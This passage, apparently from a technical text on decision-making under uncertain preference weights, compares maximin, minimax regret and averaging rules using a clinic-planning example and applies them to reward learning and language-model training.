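So far only the weights have been uncertain, but the scores can be too. For example, the person may value the first ten days saved more than the last ten, by an unknown amount. Armbruster and Delage (2015), in *Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete*, work with the set of all utility functions that fit what is known about a person's preferences, such as their choices between lotteries or a general attitude like risk aversion. This approach is now called preference-robust optimisation.

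Linear programming still applies when there are finitely many possible outcomes. The unknowns are now the outcomes' utilities, and the expected utility of any lottery is linear in them, so a choice between two lotteries gives one linear inequality. Risk aversion gives several more, because it requires each additional day to add no more utility than the one before.

In the clinic example, suppose the person is risk-averse, and that saving no days of waiting has a utility of 0 and saving 30 days has a utility of 1. Plan C saves 12.6 days, which has a utility of at least 0.42, the value if the utility curve is a straight line. Now suppose the person would also choose a sure saving of 10 days over an even chance of saving 30 days or none. Then saving 10 days has a utility of at least 0.5. Because the person is risk-averse, the curve between 10 and 30 days can't fall below a straight line from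 0.5 to 1, so knowing this one preference raises Plan C's minimum utility from 0.42 to 0.565.

*Decision Making Under Uncertainty When Preference Information Is Incomplete* gives three versions of the problem. The first maximises the lowest expected utility. The second adds constraints based on stochastic dominance, which can require an option to be at least as good as a benchmark under every utility function in the set. The third maximises the lowest certainty equivalent, the sure outcome the person would value as much as the lottery. The 2011 working draft illustrates the method by choosing an investment portfolio.

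### The choice of zero

The clinic scores equality from 0 for today's gap between districts to 1 for no gap. Suppose it instead set zero at a gap 1.5 times as wide as today's. Every equality score would rise by 0.5, but a one-point increase would still mean the same reduction in the gap. At any weight w, this adds 0.5(1 − w) to the value of every plan, so the differences between plans stay the same. The person's answers still place w between 0.3 and 0.8.

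However, the maximin choice changes from C to A, although nobody's preferences have changed. A is now worth 0.5 + 0.5w, with a minimum of 0.65 at w = 0.3. C is worth 0.92 − 0.5w, with a minimum of 0.52 at w = 0.8. Mixing doesn't solve the problem, because the best mixture also changes, from 4/9 of A to 13/18.

The reason is that maximin compares plans' values at different weights. The shift raises every plan more at w = 0.3, where equality has more weight, than at w = 0.8, so it raises A's lowest value much more than B's or C's. Adding the same amount to the scores on every criterion would not change the choice, because the weights sum to 1 and every value would rise equally. This matches the certainty-independence condition of Gilboa and Schmeidler, in which the sure outcome is the same in every state of the world. In their setting, an extra 0.5 in a single state would be a real gain, received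 only if that state occurred, whereas an extra 0.5 on a single criterion may only reflect a different zero point on its scale.

The maximin choice can also depend on the unit, which is set by a convention such as making the weights sum to 1. The convention doesn't change how plans rank at a single weight vector, but it affects comparisons across several. The table shows the maximin choice under six conventions, all of which fit the same two answers and rank the plans the same way at any given tradeoff rate.

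| Convention | Maximin choice | Its lowest value |
|---|---|---|
| Zero at today's wait and today's gap | C | 0.42 |
| Zero for equality at a gap half as wide again | A | 0.65 |
| Zero at the average value of the four plans, at each weight | C | −0.086 |
| Zero at the value of plan B, at each weight | B | 0 |
| First row, but with the weight on waiting time fixed at 1 | A | 1 |
| First row, but with the weight on equality fixed at 1 | B | 0.94 |

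Maximin, which picks the option with the highest worst-case reward, can change its choice when a constant is added to one of the possible reward functions. This is a serious problem for rewards learned from comparisons, which reveal only differences in reward and so can't determine the constant. Suppose two reward functions fit the data equally well. The first gives response X a reward of 1 and response Y a reward of 0, and the second does the reverse. Maximin ranks the responses equally because both have a lowest reward of 0. If we add 10 to both rewards in the second function, X has a lowest reward of 1 and Y still has 0, so X wins. If we add 10 to both rewards in the first function instead, Y wins.

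One remedy is to fix the level by convention. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, infer rewards from the behaviour of someone who is still learning what they like. They require the rewards of all available actions to sum to a fixed constant so that they can measure the error in an estimate. But if maximin is applied under this convention, the result depends on which options are on the list. The convention corresponds to the third row of the table, where C wins. If the list contained ten copies of plan D instead of one, the average would change and B would win, although nobody should ever choose D.

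Another remedy is to measure every option against a reference, as Syed and Schapire do with the expert. Any constant in the reward then cancels out. But the reference always scores zero, so the rule picks another option only if it is better at every feasible weight. Huang and colleagues object with an example of two routes. The expert's route scores 100 under one possible reward and 70 under another, while the alternative scores 90 under both. The alternative could be 10 worse than the expert's route, so the rule picks the expert's route. If the rewards are compared directly, the alternative has the better worst case, 90 rather than 70. That comparison, however, depends on the two rewards having the same zero point.

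Designers can also choose the zero point of a feature's scale without noticing. Syed and Schapire tested their car with no expert to observe and allowed all non-negative weights that sum to 1, so the worst-case score was the lowest feature value. They coded the three speeds as 1/2, 3/4 and 1, and coded collisions and driving on the grass as 0 when they happened and 1/2 otherwise. The speed value could therefore never be lower than either safety value, and the car drove at medium speed with no collisions. If they had coded the speeds as 0, 1/4 and 1/2, medium speed would have had a worst case of 1/4. Driving fast on the road would then have had a better worst case as long as the car was touching other cars less than half the time.

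Two further remedies avoid an arbitrary constant. Certainty equivalents measure worst cases in days or money, so shifting or rescaling a utility function doesn't affect them. Taking the best option at each weight as the zero turns maximin into minimax regret. Each remedy requires a judgement that the comparisons don't supply. Sometimes that judgement is easy to defend. If the authority wants the new plan to improve on today's service whatever the right weights are, today's service is the natural zero, and C's 0.42 is meaningful to patients. Where no zero is meaningful in this way, the maximin choice depends partly on an arbitrary choice of scale.

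### Language models and adversarial weights

Two studies from 2026 use worst-case weights to train or steer language models. Lee and colleagues train a single model, based on Llama-2-7B, to follow weights given in the prompt, such as 80 per cent harmless and 20 per cent helpful. Developers usually draw the training weights from a fixed distribution and maximise the average reward. A lemma in the paper shows how this can go wrong. Suppose a share ε of the distribution falls on weights that are hard to satisfy, and one policy earns Δ less than a balanced policy on those weights but Δ more on all the others. Its average reward is higher by (1 − 2ε)Δ, which is 0.8Δ if the hard weights make up a tenth of the distribution. Its worst-case reward is lower by Δ, provided the balanced policy earns no more on the hard weights than on the others.

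After each training batch, the method therefore has an adversary shift the distribution towards the weights at which the current model does worst. A strict worst case would put all the training on a single weight vector and switch abruptly whenever that vector changed, so the method limits how concentrated the distribution can become. The adversary's updates depend on how each reward ranks within the batch, so that a reward with larger numbers doesn't dominate. The model still trains on the raw rewards.

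The researchers tested the model on BeaverTails, a dataset of mostly harmful requests, over five runs. For harmlessness against helpfulness, the model's reward at the weights it served worst was 0.760, compared with 0.407 for Bone Soups, which blends several specialised models and was the best of the four other methods in this comparison. For humour against helpfulness, the figures were 1.084 and 0.665. The average reward was also higher, at 1.320 against 1.124 for the first pair. Training took 8.95 GPU hours, compared with 101.94 for a separate model at each of eleven weight vectors. On a summarisation task, where the two objectives hardly conflict, the new method's worst case (−0.282) was lower than that of Bone Soups (−0.184).

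The methods in these comparisons differ in many ways. An experiment on HH-RLHF, another set of assistant conversations, tests the adversary better by replacing it with three fixed distributions of weights. The distribution concentrated on balanced weights was the best of the three for harmlessness against helpfulness and the worst for humour against helpfulness. The adversary matched or beat all three on both pairs, though its lead was modest for harmlessness against helpfulness.

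The user of this model states the weights, so the experiments don't show what a system should do when it doesn't know them. They do support training for the worst case when a developer can't predict which weights users will ask for. Even then, a low reward isn't always a sign of poor training. In the clinic, the best available value is lowest at w = 0.5 because A and B conflict most there, and Lee and colleagues likewise found much lower rewards near the middle of the range than at either end.

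Luo, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *MATO*, leave the model unchanged and adjust the weights while it writes. For each preference, they compare how likely the text so far is when the prompt mentions that preference and when it doesn't. The logarithm of this ratio serves as the reward, so the zero is the model's behaviour without the preference. The weights then move towards whichever preference the text has served least:

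new weight on preference k ∝ stated weight on k × e^(−reward on k / τ).

A softer form of maximin replaces firm limits on the weights with a penalty that grows as the opponent moves them further from what the user stated. If two preferences start with weights of 0.5 each and have rewards of 2 and 1, setting τ to 1 moves the weights to about 0.27 and 0.73. A larger τ keeps them closer to the stated weights.

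Luo and colleagues tested this on 945 queries with four preferences each, and GPT-4o scored the responses from 1 to 5 on every preference. With Llama-3.2-1B, the lowest of the four scores averaged 2.25, against 2.11 for the best alternative. With the larger Qwen3-8B, the figures were 3.42 and 3.39. The method also has a second component, which strengthens the combined signal, so they tested the two parts separately on a smaller model. The lowest score was 1.62 with neither part, 1.83 with the adversarial weights alone, 1.80 with the other component alone and 1.87 with both. The adversarial weights helped, but they added much less when the other component was already in use.

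## Choosing the option with the smallest possible regret

A plan's *regret* at a given weight is the value lost by choosing it instead of the best plan for that weight. *Minimax regret* selects the plan whose largest regret over the feasible region is smallest. Unlike maximin, it compares plans only at the same weight.

The definition has three steps. The *pairwise maximum regret* of x against y is the most the person could lose by getting x instead of y:

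PMR(x, y) = the maximum of v(y, w) − v(x, w) over all w in W.

The *maximum regret* of x is the largest of these figures over all the options y. The *minimax regret* is the smallest maximum regret of any option.

| Plan | Regret at w = 0.3 | Regret at w = 0.8 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0 | 0.36 |
| B | 0 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.24 | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.016 | 0.616 | 0.616 |

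The rule picks plan A, whereas maximin picked C. C is worth 0.42 at every weight, but at w = 0.8 the person could have had 0.8 from plan A. Maximin does not count this missed gain.

A lottery does better than any single plan here too. If the system chooses A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4, its average regret is 0.6 × 0.36 = 0.216 at w = 0.3 and 0.4 × 0.54 = 0.216 at w = 0.8. As with maximin, this guarantee covers only the average over the draws.

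### What regret leaves out of the comparison

The statistician Leonard Savage introduced the rule in 1951, partly because he thought maximin "ultrapessimistic". He objected that maximin can make a decision maker act as if in complete ignorance, however much evidence comes in. Manski (2019), in *Econometrics For Decision Making*, gives the example of a trial that compares two treatments. A decision maker who uses maximin ignores the results, while in common trial designs one who uses minimax regret comes close to choosing the treatment with the better average outcome. Maximum regret appeals to Manski because it measures how much worse a decision can be when the true state of the world is unknown. An option with a small maximum regret is nearly the best one whatever that state is.

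Anderson and Zachary (2022), in *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty*, give a practical reason from energy planning to use regret rather than maximin. Suppose a planner is deciding how much electricity capacity to build, and in one scenario the country also pays for a hydrogen network. The hydrogen costs are the same whatever the planner decides, but they could make that scenario the worst one and so determine the maximin choice. They don't affect regret, because regret is the difference between options within the same scenario. The zero point of a scale also cancels, so measuring equality from a wider gap between districts leaves every figure in the table unchanged.

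Minimax regret solves only half of maximin's problem with scales, because regret still depends on the unit used to measure it. The table measures regret with weights that sum to 1. If the weight on waiting time is instead fixed at 1, regret is measured in days of waiting. A's largest regret is then 36 days, C's is 24 and B's is about 20, so the rule picks B. At w = 0.3 a day saved is worth relatively little, so it takes many days to make up for A's poor score on equality. Planners who count costs in money have a natural unit, but someone unsure how days trade against equality has to choose one.

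### Computing the largest regret

A computer finds a pairwise maximum regret by solving the dominance test's linear program with the sign reversed, which gives the weights at which y beats x by the most. Each option needs one program per rival, which makes 12 for the clinic's four plans. *RIGA* (Benabbou, Leroy and Lust, 2023) points out that the same method works for any value function that is linear in its weights, even if it isn't linear in the scores. For example, an ordered weighted average attaches one weight to an option's worst score, another to its second worst, and so on, so it can express a preference for balanced options.

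They note that further answers from the person can never raise the minimax regret. If it reaches zero, the chosen option is best at every remaining weight, so a system can also use minimax regret to decide when to stop asking questions.

When there are too many options to list, programs use *constraint generation*. The program keeps a short list of pairs, each made up of a rival option and a weight at which that rival does well. It finds the option whose largest regret against the listed pairs is smallest, then searches all rivals and weights for the pair that gives this option the most regret. If that regret is larger than the regret from any listed pair, the program adds the new pair and repeats the process. Otherwise it stops.

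In the clinic example, suppose the list of threats starts with plan A at w = 0.8. The best choice against this threat is A itself, which has no regret. The search then finds that A has a regret of 0.36 against plan B at w = 0.3. With both threats on the list, A is still the best choice, with a maximum regret of 0.36. No other threat gives A a larger regret, so the program stops after two rounds.

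Braziunas and Boutilier (2012), in *Minimax regret based elicitation of generalized additive utilities*, used constraint generation to choose a rental car from about 61 billion possible configurations. The person's preferences had 378 unknown parameters, because the model let up to five features of a car interact. Finding the car with the smallest maximum regret took about a second. They recommend minimising maximum regret when nobody has a probability distribution over the person's possible preferences.

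The rule's choice depends on only a few extreme points of the region. Anderson and Zachary prove that if a planner chooses n quantities from a convex set, and the costs or regrets satisfy mild conditions, then at most n + 1 scenarios determine the result. They warn that planners who avoid arbitrary probabilities may just be choosing arbitrary scenarios instead. The rule can also be sensitive to small changes in the region. In the clinic example, if the person's first answer had put the lower limit on w at 0.28 instead of 0.3, A's largest regret would be 0.396 and the rule would pick C.

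### How an unchosen option can change the choice

Suppose the clinic adds plan F, which closes the gap between districts completely and saves no time, so it scores 0 on waiting time and 1 on equality. F is worth 1 − w, which is 0.7 at w = 0.3 and 0.2 at w = 0.8.

| Plan | Largest regret without F | Largest regret with F |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| B | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| C | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| D | 0.616 | 0.616 |
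| F | – | 0.60 |

The choice moves from A to C, although the system doesn't choose F and nothing about A or C has changed. C is an odd winner because it loses to A, B and F when the rule is applied to C and just one of them, and it isn't the best plan at any weight.

This violates a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives, which says that adding an option should change the choice only if the new option is chosen. The statistician Herman Chernoff raised this objection in 1954. *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) explains that no single ranking of the options can represent the choices of someone who minimises regret. It gives an example in which three of four actions tie, but after removing one of the three, only one of the other two remains acceptable. Anderson and Zachary show that with three or more scenarios, someone choosing between pairs can even prefer A to B, B to C,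 and C to A.

*Decision-Making with Belief Functions* (2018) treats the violation as a good reason to reject minimax regret and favours the Hurwicz criterion, a weighted average of each option's highest and lowest values. But when the uncertainty is about tradeoff weights, the Hurwicz criterion, like maximin, depends on where each scale's zero is set.

The violation also makes the rule open to manipulation. Anderson and Zachary prove that if an option is the single best in some scenario, someone can make it the minimax regret choice by adding another option with suitably chosen costs. This matters when firms propose the projects. Britain's National Grid uses the rule, under the name "least worst regret", to help decide each year which network reinforcements to start. In one of Anderson and Zachary's examples, the rule selects projects X and Y when only those two are on offer, but selects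 Y alone when project Z is also on offer.

Fixed scales limit this kind of manipulation. In the clinic, no added plan with scores between 0 and 1 could make B the choice. To raise C's largest regret to B's level, the new plan would need a value of at least 0.96 at some feasible weight, and any plan that good would be chosen instead.

### Replies to the objection

Supporters of the rule reply first that most irrelevant options don't affect the choice. An option's regret at each weight is the gap between its value and the best value available, so adding an option that is never strictly best can't change any other option's regret. The economist Jörg Stoye derived minimax regret from axioms that include this weaker form of independence. *Maximin Safety* (2015) notes that this axiom rules out the decoy effect, in which a seller adds a clearly inferior product to make another look better. The clinic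 could list ten copies of plan D without changing the choice. Plan F can change it because F is the best plan at every feasible weight below 0.5.

A second reply is that violating the condition is not in itself a fault. Sen argued in 1993 that we can't judge whether choices are reasonable from their consistency alone, without knowing the context. Manski, who asks only that a rule respect dominance, notes that a unique minimax regret choice is never dominated. In the clinic, adding F makes a relevant difference because, if the right weight is 0.3, a person who gets plan A now misses out on 0.40 instead of 0.36. A and C were already close, so this change reverses their ranking.

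Expected utility satisfies the independence axiom, which says that mixing two options with the same third option never changes how the two rank. *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret* (2013) describes how maximin and minimax regret differ from it. Maximin satisfies the axiom only when the third option is a sure outcome, but its ranking of two options doesn't depend on what else is on the list. Minimax regret satisfies the axiom as long as every option on the list is mixed in the same way, but adding or removing an option can change how the others rank. Anderson and Zachary prove that, under mild conditions, a regret-based rule can avoid this dependence only by minimising expected cost for some set of probabilities. For an AI with uncertain weights, this would mean using a single average weight vector.

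Lotteries reduce the problem. With them, adding F to the list shifts the system's behaviour slightly instead of making it switch from A to C. The lowest maximum regret a lottery can achieve rises from 0.216 to 0.24. One of the best lotteries still chooses A with probability 0.6 but gives the remaining 0.4 to F instead of B. Another uses only A and B, with probabilities 5/9 and 4/9.

These replies make the rule defensible only if the options on the list are real alternatives. Regret is supposed to measure what the person loses because the system doesn't know the weights. If the clinic has no budget for F, or the health authority has forbidden it, the person loses nothing when the system doesn't choose it. An AI should therefore count an option as available only if it can carry the option out now, has permission to, and has scores for it as reliable as those for the other options.

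If an AI searches for its own options, a longer search may find another option that, like F, changes the choice without being chosen itself. Benabbou and colleagues, for instance, compute regret only over the current set of candidate solutions, because computing it over all solutions would take too long. The result may understate the loss relative to everything the system could do. Constraint generation avoids this problem when it can search the whole set of feasible options. Otherwise, the system can at least fix its list before calculating regret, then remove each unchosen option in turn to see whether the choice changes. In the clinic, this check would flag plan F, and a person could then decide whether it belongs on the list.

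### Worst-case loss in reward learning

Lazzati and Metelli extend this approach to any use of a learned reward. They observe that most reward-learning methods pick an arbitrary reward function from the feasible set and treat it as the true one. These methods also don't estimate how large the resulting error could be.

In their framework, a problem consists of some feedback and an *application*, the task for which someone wants the reward. Each application has a loss, L(r, x), which is how badly output x would do if r were the true reward. The robust choice is the x with the smallest worst-case loss:

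minimise over x: the maximum of L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set.

If the task is to plan, x is a policy and L is its regret, the gap between its expected reward and that of the best policy under r. The robust choice is therefore the minimax regret policy. Other tasks have other losses. If the task is to imitate someone, for example, the loss is the difference between the learner's expected reward and theirs. If the task is to output a reward function, the robust answer may lie outside the feasible set, though earlier methods always looked inside it.

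Lazzati and Metelli call the smallest achievable worst-case loss the *uninformativeness* of the feedback for the application. In the clinic it is 0.36 if the system must choose one plan, or 0.216 if it may use a lottery. How informative the same feedback is depends on the task. If only plans B and D were on the list, the person's two answers would settle the choice and the uninformativeness would be zero.

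The Rob-ReL algorithm handles one application, estimating how much a person prefers one policy to another. It finds the smallest (m) and largest (M) differences in expected reward consistent with the feedback. The robust estimate is the midpoint, (M + m)/2, and its worst-case error is half the width of the range, (M − m)/2. Both searches are convex optimisation problems, and the data and computation required grow polynomially with the size of the environment.

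The preference of the imaginary road user described earlier could lie anywhere from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated it at 0.2, with a worst-case error of 0.82. The actual error was 0.19, while an estimate based on an arbitrary feasible reward could have been off by as much as 1.64. The experiment had only three unknown rewards and used exact models of the policies and the environment, so it illustrates the method but doesn't test it on realistic data. An estimate like this shows which policy the person prefers only if it is further from zero than its worst-case error.

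With two options, the midpoint of the range determines which has the smaller maximum regret. In the clinic, the value of A minus that of B ranges from −0.36 to 0.54. The midpoint, 0.09, is above zero, so A is the minimax-regret choice. *Orthogonal Policy Learning with Ordinal Outcomes* (Zhang, Luo and He, 2026) reaches the same kind of rule for treatments. Nobody can observe how the same person would have fared both with and without a treatment, so the data give only a lower and an upper bound on the chance that it helps. If the gain from treating someone who benefits equals the loss from treating someone who doesn't, treatment is the minimax-regret choice when the midpoint of the bounds is above one half. With bounds of 0.3 and 0.8, the midpoint is 0.55, so the choice is to treat.

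### Regret in learning from human feedback

Developers often train a language model to produce responses that score highly on a reward model fitted to people's comparisons. The reward model is only an estimate, and after a certain point further training raises the scores but makes the responses worse. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) addresses this by minimising the worst-case regret over a set of possible rewards.

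The set contains every probability distribution over reward functions that lies within a Wasserstein distance δ of the learned reward model on each prompt. This distance measures how far rewards have to move to turn one distribution into another. Because only average rewards affect a policy's expected reward, the set can be simplified. The version used for training contains all rewards whose changes from the learned ones add up to at most δ over the possible responses to a prompt. Unlike the clinic's region, which comes directly from the person's answers, this set surrounds a single estimate, and the designers choose its size.

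Suppose a prompt has three possible responses with learned rewards r of 1, 0.8 and 0, and δ is 1. If the model gives response i the probability πᵢ, the two worst cases are

lowest value = π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + π₃r₃ − δ · (the largest πᵢ)

largest regret = δ + (the largest rᵢ − δπᵢ) − (π₁r₁ + π₂r₂ + π₃r₃).

To maximise the lowest value, the model should give the first two responses a probability of 0.5 each, even though the first has the higher learned reward. To minimise the largest regret, it should give them 0.6 and 0.4, which makes the largest regret 0.48, compared with 0.6 for the even split. Wang and colleagues prove that if the learned rewards rank the responses correctly, the regret-based policy has at least as high a true expected reward as the policy based on worst-case value.

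Worst-case regret is often much harder to compute than worst-case value, but in this setting the solution has a simple form. As δ grows, the model moves probability from the top response, first to the next-best responses and only later to weaker ones. A real model has too many possible responses to list, so the training method samples a group of them and adds a bonus to their rewards, favouring responses with high learned rewards but low probability. The reward model is likely to be more accurate near the model's starting point, so the method also increases δ as the model moves away from that point.

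They trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on prompts from a set of assistant conversations. A separate, larger reward model scored the results. The table shows each method's largest improvement in this score during training, averaged over five runs.

| Method | Peak improvement |
|---|---|
| Regret, with a bonus spread over the sampled responses and a growing δ | 1.43 |
| GRPO, a standard training method | 1.27 |
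| PPO, another standard method | 1.20 |
| Regret, with the whole bonus on one sampled response | 1.17 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 |

Both regret methods did much better than worst-case value, which had the same information about δ. This supports the claim that worst-case value is too cautious here. The evidence that regret improves on ordinary training is weaker, because the simpler regret method did worse than both standard ones. The advantage over GRPO therefore depends on how Wang and colleagues spread the bonus and adjusted δ, as well as on using regret. In addition, the judge was a reward model, not a group of people, and Wang and colleagues used a stronger reward model to tune the method's settings.

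## Averaging over the region or using one representative weight vector

Maximin and minimax regret do not depend on how likely each weight in the region is. A third approach puts a probability distribution over the region and chooses the option with the highest average value. If every w from 0.3 to 0.8 is equally likely, plan A averages 0.55, B 0.46, C 0.42 and D about 0.41, so the system chooses A.

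### What a worst-case rule ignores

Savage's objection that maximin ignores evidence applies here too, because a system nearly always has some reason to think certain weights more likely than others. Suppose the clinic system assigns a 99 per cent probability to w being 0.8 and 1 per cent to it being 0.3. Plan A is then worth 0.795 on average. Maximin still picks C, worth 0.42, because A would be worth only 0.3 at the unlikely weight. In effect, maximin values A as if w were certainly 0.3 and B as if w were certainly 0.8, although these assumptions contradict each other.

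The economist John Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, made the same complaint about John Rawls's theory of justice, in which people use maximin to choose society's principles without knowing their own place in it. Harsanyi argued that the rule leads to absurd decisions. For example, a New Yorker would have to turn down an excellent job in Chicago for a dull one at home because the plane might crash. The example is a little unfair to maximin, because crash rates, unlike a stranger's tradeoff weights, are well known. Salo and Hämäläinen find choosing the option with the highest expected value appealing in principle, but warn that eliciting a full probability distribution over the weights would take a major effort.

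### Why a single choice needs only the average weights

For one choice, the system doesn't need the full distribution. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so if the scores are fixed,

average of v(x, w) = (average w₁) · score₁(x) + … + (average wₙ) · scoreₙ(x).

The right-hand side is the value of x at the mean weight vector. Maximising expected value therefore gives the same choice as treating the mean weights as the true ones, however widely the distribution is spread. In the clinic, A beats B exactly when the mean of w is above 0.5. When the distribution is uniform, the mean is the *centroid* of the region.

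The result also holds for reward learning. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combine prior knowledge with an expert's actions to get a probability distribution over reward functions. A system can then maximize average return by planning for the mean reward function, which is an ordinary planning problem.

Averaging also avoids several problems with maximin and minimax regret. Moving the zero of a scale adds the same amount to every plan's average, so the ranking stays the same. Adding plan F, which averages 0.45, leaves A as the choice. A lottery never averages more than the best plan in it, so randomising has no advantage. If the region is convex, the mean weight vector lies inside it, so the chosen plan is E-admissible.

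Some statements leave gaps in the range of possible weights. Salo and Hämäläinen mention a person who says only that the most important attribute is either cost or quality. Suppose the clinic's person had said that one of the two criteria has a weight of at least 0.7, but not which one. Then w is at most 0.3 or at least 0.7, and its mean could easily be 0.5, which the person has ruled out. If plan C scored 0.52 on both criteria, averaging would choose it, although B is better at every weight up to 0.3 and A is better at every weight from 0.7 up.

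The result fails if the weights and the scores vary together, for instance if the authorities that care most about equality are also the ones where plan B would work best. It also covers only a single choice with no chance to learn more first.

### Weights from a ranking

People can often rank criteria when they can't weigh them. Analysts then commonly use the *rank-order centroid*, the average of all the weight vectors that respect the ranking. Roszkowska (2013), in *Rank Ordering Criteria Weighting Methods*, starts with two criteria. The higher weight must lie between 0.5 and 1, so if every value in that range is equally likely, it averages 0.75, and the other weight averages 0.25. With n criteria, the weight of the one ranked i is

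(1/n) · (1/i + 1/(i + 1) + … + 1/n).

For three criteria, the region is a triangle with corners (1, 0, 0), (1/2, 1/2, 0) and (1/3, 1/3, 1/3). Its centroid is the average of the corners, which gives weights of 0.611, 0.278 and 0.111. The first weight, for example, is (1 + 1/2 + 1/3)/3.

Roszkowska adds that the centroid method minimises the largest possible error in each weight. That is true for two criteria but not for three. With three criteria, the first weight can be anything from 1/3 to 1, so the centroid's 0.611 could be wrong by as much as 0.389, while a guess of 0.667 could be wrong by at most 0.333.

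Other formulas turn the same ranking into different weights. The *rank sum* makes them proportional to 3, 2 and 1, which gives 0.5, 0.333 and 0.167. Danielson (2023), in *Surrogate Weight Research Directions in MCDA*, notes that the centroid tends to favour the top criterion. But *Decision Quality Using Ranked Attribute Weights* found the centroid more accurate than the other rank-based formulas it tested.

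### The share of the region in which each option is best

A single average hides how much the options' ranking varies across the region. *Stochastic multicriteria acceptability analysis*, or SMAA, shows this variation by drawing a large sample of weight vectors from the region, ranking the options at each one and counting the results. *Inducing a probability distribution in Stochastic Multicriteria Acceptability Analysis* (Arcidiacono, Corrente and Greco, 2023) defines its two main outputs. The *rank acceptability index* is the probability that an option takes a given place in the ranking, and the *pairwise winning index* is the probability that one option beats another. With w uniform, the clinic's rank acceptability indices are as follows.

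| Plan | First | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 4% | 12% | 24% |
| B | 40% | 20% | 40% | 0% |
| C | 0% | 40% | 35% | 25% |
| D | 0% | 36% | 13% | 51% |

A is the most likely to be best, but it is also last in about a quarter of the region, while B is never last. D ranks second in more than a third of the region, even though B beats it everywhere.

SMAA can also describe the kind of person who would want each option. *Mitigating subjectivity and bias in AI development indices* (2024), which applies SMAA to country rankings, does this with a *central weight vector*, the average of the weights at which an option comes first. For the options here, it is 0.65 for A and 0.4 for B, and C has none because it never comes first. An authority that can't state its weights may still recognise its priorities in one of these two profiles.

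Choosing the option that is best in the largest share of the region can give a different result from choosing the one with the highest average value, because the share ignores how much an option wins by. If C scored 0.56 on both criteria, A would be best in 48 per cent of the region, C in 27 per cent and B in 25 per cent, but C would have the highest average value, 0.56 against 0.55 for A. The shares are more useful for describing the region than for choosing an option.

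### Whether a uniform distribution is neutral

The percentages are also only as reliable as the distribution they assume. *Group Decision Making with Incomplete Information* (2016) measures the volume of the region that supports each conclusion, and turns these volumes into probabilities only by assuming a uniform distribution over the parameters. Danielson gives the usual defence of that assumption, which is that if nothing is known beyond the constraints, the centroid doesn't arbitrarily favour any corner of the region and so can be treated as a neutral compromise.

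This depends on what the distribution is uniform over. The clinic's tradeoff can be written as w or as the ratio (1 − w)/w, which is how much closing the whole gap between districts is worth, in units of 30 days off the average wait. When w runs from 0.3 to 0.8, closing the gap is worth between 7.5 and 70 days. An analyst who thinks in days might well treat every figure in that range as equally likely.

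| Quantity assumed uniform | Mean of w | Share of probability where A is best | Highest average value |
|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0.55 | 60% | A |
| (1 − w)/w | 0.471 | 36% | B |
| w/(1 − w) | 0.649 | 84% | A |
| Logarithm of either ratio | 0.561 | 62% | A |

All four rows fit the person's two answers equally well, and each describes an analyst who claims to know nothing beyond those answers. But the second row leads to a different plan from the others.

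Changing the length of a scale has a similar effect. If the waiting-time scale ran to 120 days instead of 30, the same answers would imply a weight on waiting time between about 0.63 and 0.94, with A and B tied at 0.8. A uniform distribution over this range has a mean of 0.786, which is below the tie point, so B wins.

Maximum entropy, the rule of picking the most spread-out distribution, doesn't determine which distribution to use, because the entropy of a continuous quantity also depends on how one measures it. The logarithm is easier to justify than the other three because it gives the same distribution if the ratio is inverted, and rescaling only shifts that distribution. But these properties of logarithms give no reason to expect the person's weights to be distributed that way.

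Even when the distribution is agreed, which option has the higher average can depend on how the weights are scaled. In the second row of the table, where the weights sum to 1, B averages 0.523 and A 0.471. If the weight on equality is instead fixed at 1, A averages 1.07 and B 1.01, because values are then larger where waiting time matters most, so those possibilities count for more in the average. The SMAA shares don't depend on the scaling, since they use only the ranking at each weight. A is best with a probability of 36 per cent under both conventions.

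A uniform distribution is therefore a convention. It is harmless when the other reasonable conventions lead to the same option, but in the clinic they lead to different options.

### Better grounds for a distribution

Bayesians can reply that the distribution doesn't have to be uniform. One alternative is to ask the person for tentative preferences as well as firm ones. Arcidiacono and colleagues use tentative statements such as "I have a certain tendency to prefer a to b". Their method samples weight vectors that fit the firm preferences, averages them to get a reference vector, and gives each vector a probability that falls with its distance from the reference. In one version, the method sets how fast the probability falls so that the tentative preferences are as likely as possible.

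The clinic shows a weakness of this design. The reference is 0.55, the middle of the interval, and any distribution that falls evenly on both sides of it has a mean of 0.55. B is best only when the weight is below 0.5. If the person leaned towards B, the method could at most flatten the distribution, which would put 40 per cent of the probability below 0.5, and A would still win. An earlier method without this restriction could put more than half there, but Arcidiacono and colleagues object that it can assign very different probabilities to nearly identical weights.

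A system can also update a distribution as the person makes choices. Bourdache, Perny and Spanjaard (2020), in *Bayesian preference elicitation for multiobjective combinatorial optimization*, start from a bell-shaped distribution over the weights and assume that each answer contains some random error. A mistaken answer then makes the right weights less likely instead of excluding them. They recommend the option with the smallest *maximum expected regret*, which averages the loss against each rival over the weights and then takes the worst rival:

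expected regret of x against y = average of max(0, v(y, w) − v(x, w)).

With w uniform, the largest of these figures is 0.072 for A, 0.144 for C and 0.162 for B, so the rule picks A.

Bourdache and colleagues list the choice of a starting distribution among the difficulties of an earlier Bayesian method, and more answers may not remove this difficulty. If the person answers without error and the questions never distinguish between weights from 0.3 to 0.8, every answer is equally probable at all of those weights. Bayes' rule then leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, however many answers come in. In a partially identified problem, the data determine only the edges of the region, so the relative probabilities inside it come from the starting distribution.

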